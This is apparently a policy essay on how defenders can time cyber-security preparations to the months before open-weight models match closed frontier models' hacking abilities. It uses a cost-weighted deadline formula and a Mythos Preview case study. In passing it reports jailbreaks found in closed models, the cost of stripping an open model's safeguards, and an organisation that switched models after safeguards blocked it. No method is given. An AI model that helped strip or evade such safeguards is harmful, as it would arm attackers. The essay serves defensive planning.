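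The threshold also needs a minimum success rate. Vonk relays results from a second Anthropic test, in which models had to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. GLM-5.3 therefore passed if the threshold is succeeding at all, but if the threshold is succeeding reliably, neither GLM-5.3 nor Mythos Preview had passed it, and the catch-up time has not begun.

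Finally, the planner needs a range, because an average is a poor deadline. If catch-up times spread evenly around the average, the open-weight model will arrive before then half the time. AISI measured 4 to 7 months for recent models and 6 to 10 months for 2025 models, so a range of 4 to 10 months covers both. The upper end also allows for the wait between open-weight releases.

### How cautious to be

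Within a range of 4 to 10 months, the right date to finish depends on whether finishing late or early would do more harm. An organisation that finishes late is exposed while attackers have the model, but finishing early means that staff put off other work and rushed updates break things.

Call the cost of each month of exposure u and the cost of each month of finishing early o. Let F(t) be the probability that capable weights are out by month t. Moving the deadline slightly later adds exposure if the weights are already out, which has probability F(t). If they aren't, it saves some of the cost of being early. The best deadline is where the two effects balance:

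u × F(t) = o × (1 − F(t))

F(t) = o / (u + o)

Suppose that a month of exposure is three times as bad as a month of finishing early, and that catch-up times are spread evenly over 4 to 10 months. Then F(t) is 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. The planner should finish a quarter of the way through the range, which is 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5 months after the closed model first showed the ability, and accept a 25% chance that an open-weight model catches up sooner.

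Other ratios of the two costs give other deadlines for the same range:

| Cost of a month of exposure compared with a month of being early | Accepted chance of finishing late | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 7 months |
| 3 times as high | 25% | 5.5 months |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 4.6 months |

Choosing the best deadline reduces the expected cost moderately. With the ratio of three, the expected cost is 2.25 times o for a deadline of 5.5 months and 3 times o for the midpoint, 7 months. It is also 3 times o for the earliest possible date, 4 months, because the planner then nearly always finishes too soon.

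All these costs are invented, and a real organisation would struggle to estimate u. But it only needs a rough estimate of the ratio, because raising the ratio from 3 to 9 brings the deadline forward by less than a month.

The rule also helps when the data are poor, because a planner who accepts a 25% chance of finishing late needs to know only when the earliest quarter of cases arrive. Nobody can measure the slowest cases yet, but whether they take 10 months or 20 makes no difference as long as a quarter of the probability still lies before 5.5 months.

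The formula counts every month of exposure as equally harmful. If criminals adopt a new model gradually, the first month does less harm than later ones, and a slightly later deadline would be reasonable. An earlier deadline would make sense for an organisation with a single irreplaceable secret, because the first successful attack does all the damage.

### The case of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced both Mythos Preview and its hacking ability on April 7, 2026, so there was no publication delay to subtract. Anthropic gave no figure for the catch-up time and wrote only that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

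AISI had not yet published its measurements, so a planner that week had four sets of figures. Of these, only Lyptus Research's came from measuring the lag in hacking. Epoch AI's, from October 2025, was an average lag for general ability. In Platformer, Alex Stamos estimated a lag of about six months for finding bugs. A few days later, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that open models usually reproduce an ability 6 to 18 months after it exists inside a closed lab, and asked whether they were really only 6 to 9 months behind in cybersecurity.

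| Estimate | Catch-up time | Date implied | Compared with GLM-5.3's weights, due about August 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 3 months | July 7, 2026 | 7 weeks early |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | 5.7 months | about September 28, 2026 | 1 month late |
| Stamos, finding bugs | about 6 months | about October 7, 2026 | nearly 6 weeks late |
| Lambert, lag | 6 to 9 months | October 2026 to January 2027 | 6 to 19 weeks late |
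| Lambert, delay from inside the lab | 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | 6 weeks to 13 months late |

Every lag estimate that was specific to hacking or came from Lambert's article was too long for exploits. A planner who used the best-matched measurement, from Lyptus Research, would have finished preparing a month after the weights came out.

The cost-weighted rule would have done better if the planner had happened to choose a low enough upper limit. Suppose the range ran from 3 months, the shortest figure, to 9 months, the upper end of Lambert's lag, and exposure again counted as three times as bad as preparing early. The rule picks the point a quarter of the way through that range, which is 4.5 months, or August 22, six days before the weights were due. With Lambert's 18 months as the upper limit, it gives 6.75 months, or the end of October, two months too late.

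One reason to prefer 9 months was that Lambert counted the longer delay from when an ability first exists inside a lab, before it is announced. But a careful planner could have chosen otherwise. In this case, including the short general estimate helped more than the formula did. Leaving that estimate out and using 6 to 9 months would also have given a date at the end of October.

Even the better date left little time to prepare. A software maker that needed all 135 days of Anthropic's disclosure process had to start by April 9, two days after the announcement, to finish by August 22. But most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview in April and could begin only with general measures, such as faster patching.

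Waiting for CAISI to confirm GLM-5.3's ability would have taken about three more weeks. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

In early December, the date for complete attacks still had to be estimated, because no official test published by the end of October reported an open-weight model completing "Cooling Tower". A catch-up time of 7 months from May 13 would put the match in mid-December 2026. If open-weight models kept to their old pace and first had to make up Mythos Preview's lead over the trend, it could take about 14 months, until July 2027. An organisation that accepts the same ratio of costs could reasonably set its deadline a quarter of the way from the first date to the second, in early February 2027. The two dates are far apart because AISI has few cyber ranges and open-weight models have progressed unevenly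 on them.

### Events that should change the date

A new open-weight release matters most. The planner should test it against each threshold on the list, or use someone else's test of the same task. The horizon becomes zero for every threshold the model passes, and the remaining gap to the others may be much smaller than before. GLM-5.3 came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its results on exploit benchmarks, so a date set in June needed changing in August.

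When closed models jump ahead, their new abilities need their own dates, but the dates for earlier abilities don't change. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend. That jump did not delay the arrival of an open-weight model equal to Opus 4.6. Even without a jump, the list goes out of date quickly. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI found before Mythos Preview, closed models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after half a year.

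If a closed model's weights leak publicly, the catch-up time ends that day. A thief who keeps the weights secret ends it only for those with access to them, and defenders may not find out about the theft. Platformer noted that Mythos Preview had sharply increased the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights. Anthropic had revealed the model's existence two weeks early through a misconfigured publishing system, although no weights leaked.

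A small risk of a leak changes the deadline only a little. In the illustration with a range of 4 to 10 months, adding a 1% chance each month that the weights leak moves the deadline from 5.5 to about 5.3 months, roughly a week earlier. An organisation that expects states to steal the weights and use them against it should make a separate calculation, with a catch-up time close to zero.

A developer's announcement can give planners a date to use instead of an estimate. When Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, a planner who had been working with a range of months had a fairly firm deadline. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that the delay showed Chinese management of open-weight risks becoming more sophisticated. Such delays help defenders most when they come with early access, as this one did. If a developer cancels a release, the planner should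 postpone the date only until the next developer's likely release.

The date also moves later as time passes without an open-weight model matching the closed one. Suppose this has gone on for six months in the same illustration. The remaining cases are spread over 6 to 10 months, and a quarter of the way through them is 7 months. That is later than the original deadline of 5.5 months, but only one month away. An organisation that has finished its work can ignore the change, while one that is late has a little more time than it expected but should not assume that the danger has passed.

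### How governments and companies use the interval

On June 22, 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint call to action. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that frontier models will change attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." It adds that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months.

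The agencies recommend five practical actions:

- reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach, and isolate those that don't need to be exposed
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates
- limit who can use critical systems, with strong authentication
- test plans for responding to a breach, on the assumption that breaches will happen

They acknowledge that none of these is new. They also urge organisations to use AI to find flaws and respond to incidents faster.

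The statement gives no number of months and does not mention open-weight models. Uren took it as an admission that restricting access no longer works. That goes further than the text, although the call to prepare makes the most sense if attackers will soon have such models.

The five actions also have very different defence times, and the agencies leave each organisation to work these out. A company can disconnect an unnecessary server in a day, while replacing an old hospital or factory system can take years. An organisation that starts the slow work first and has the quick measures ready can still reduce its exposure if the weights are released earlier than expected.

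Britain's advice is similar. AISI reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences, and argues that AISI's lag estimate strengthens that message. Neither institution turns the estimate into a deadline. The Next Web reports that the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but that it does not cover open-source ones. Such a review can record when a closed model first shows an ability, but not when an open-weight model matches it.

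AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs more safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compares these thresholds, which differ in whether they take account of what is already publicly available. Amazon's threshold applies when a model would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, but it counts only material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold if it automates either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, regardless of what else is available.

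Amazon's and OpenAI's wordings lead to different results once an open-weight model catches up. If a new closed model is exactly as good at hacking as a model anyone can download, it may add no material uplift under Amazon's wording, since attackers already have an equivalent tool. Under OpenAI's wording, it is as dangerous as it would have been a year earlier. The Forum's advice is closer to Amazon's approach, because the Forum suggests testing whether a model does significantly better than "other available baseline resources".

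Both approaches are reasonable for deciding how to treat one more closed model, but a relative threshold can mislead someone outside the company. A result of "no additional uplift" may mean the model is weak, or it may mean open-weight models have become strong. The second case is worse for a hospital or a bank. A company's report would be more useful if it gave the absolute result and named the open-weight model used for comparison.

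The same comparison affects how long strict safeguards on a closed model are worthwhile. Before the relevance date, they can keep an ability from criminals. Afterwards, they still stop careless attackers and let the developer see some misuse, but they may hinder defenders more. Axios reported that when the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, and the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

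### Objections to planning by a date

The date may look more precise than it is. In the Mythos Preview case, reasonable choices of range gave deadlines from August to October. Planners should round to whole months and give the range alongside the deadline. But an organisation that refuses to choose a date still has one in practice, because its budget and patching schedule determine when it will be ready.

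The uncertainty also affects the start date for only some defences. If catch-up takes between 4 and 10 months, a defence that takes a year should start immediately, and one that takes a day can wait until an open-weight developer announces a release. Choosing 5 or 7 months as the estimate changes the start date only for work that takes several months, and an error of a few weeks is usually tolerable for that work.

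**Criminals already misuse closed models.** The calculation needs an addition to handle cases like the hacker in Ethiopia, who had no need to wait for open weights. Attackers get a usable ability on whichever date comes first:

- an open-weight model matches the closed one
- the public can use the closed model and its safeguards don't stop them

Opus 4.6 had no cyber filters, so RAND's finding applied to most criminals from the model's release, months before GLM-5.2 came out.

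The lag still matters where safeguards are strong. The Next Web reports that Opus 4.7 refused offensive tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on the model. The same article describes a test in which the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so planners can't assume that every closed model is well protected. They should treat weakly protected closed models as a present danger and use the relevance date only for abilities behind strong safeguards.

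**Running a large model is expensive.** In April, Lambert guessed that a model on the scale of Mythos would have about 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing roughly $10,000 a day. He concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than download it.

This argument is weaker now that GLM-5.3, with less than a tenth of that number of parameters, has come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Attackers can also rent hardware, although the hosting company might notice what they are doing. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each, and Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. A small criminal group could afford both.

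Cost is a better reason to set a later date when an attacker will only use a private computer. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. That finding covered general ability, and hacking could take longer. Applied to Mythos Preview, it suggests a second relevance date of around April 2027, when a person with one good graphics card might have similar abilities. The earlier date is still right for organised groups, which can pay for larger hardware.
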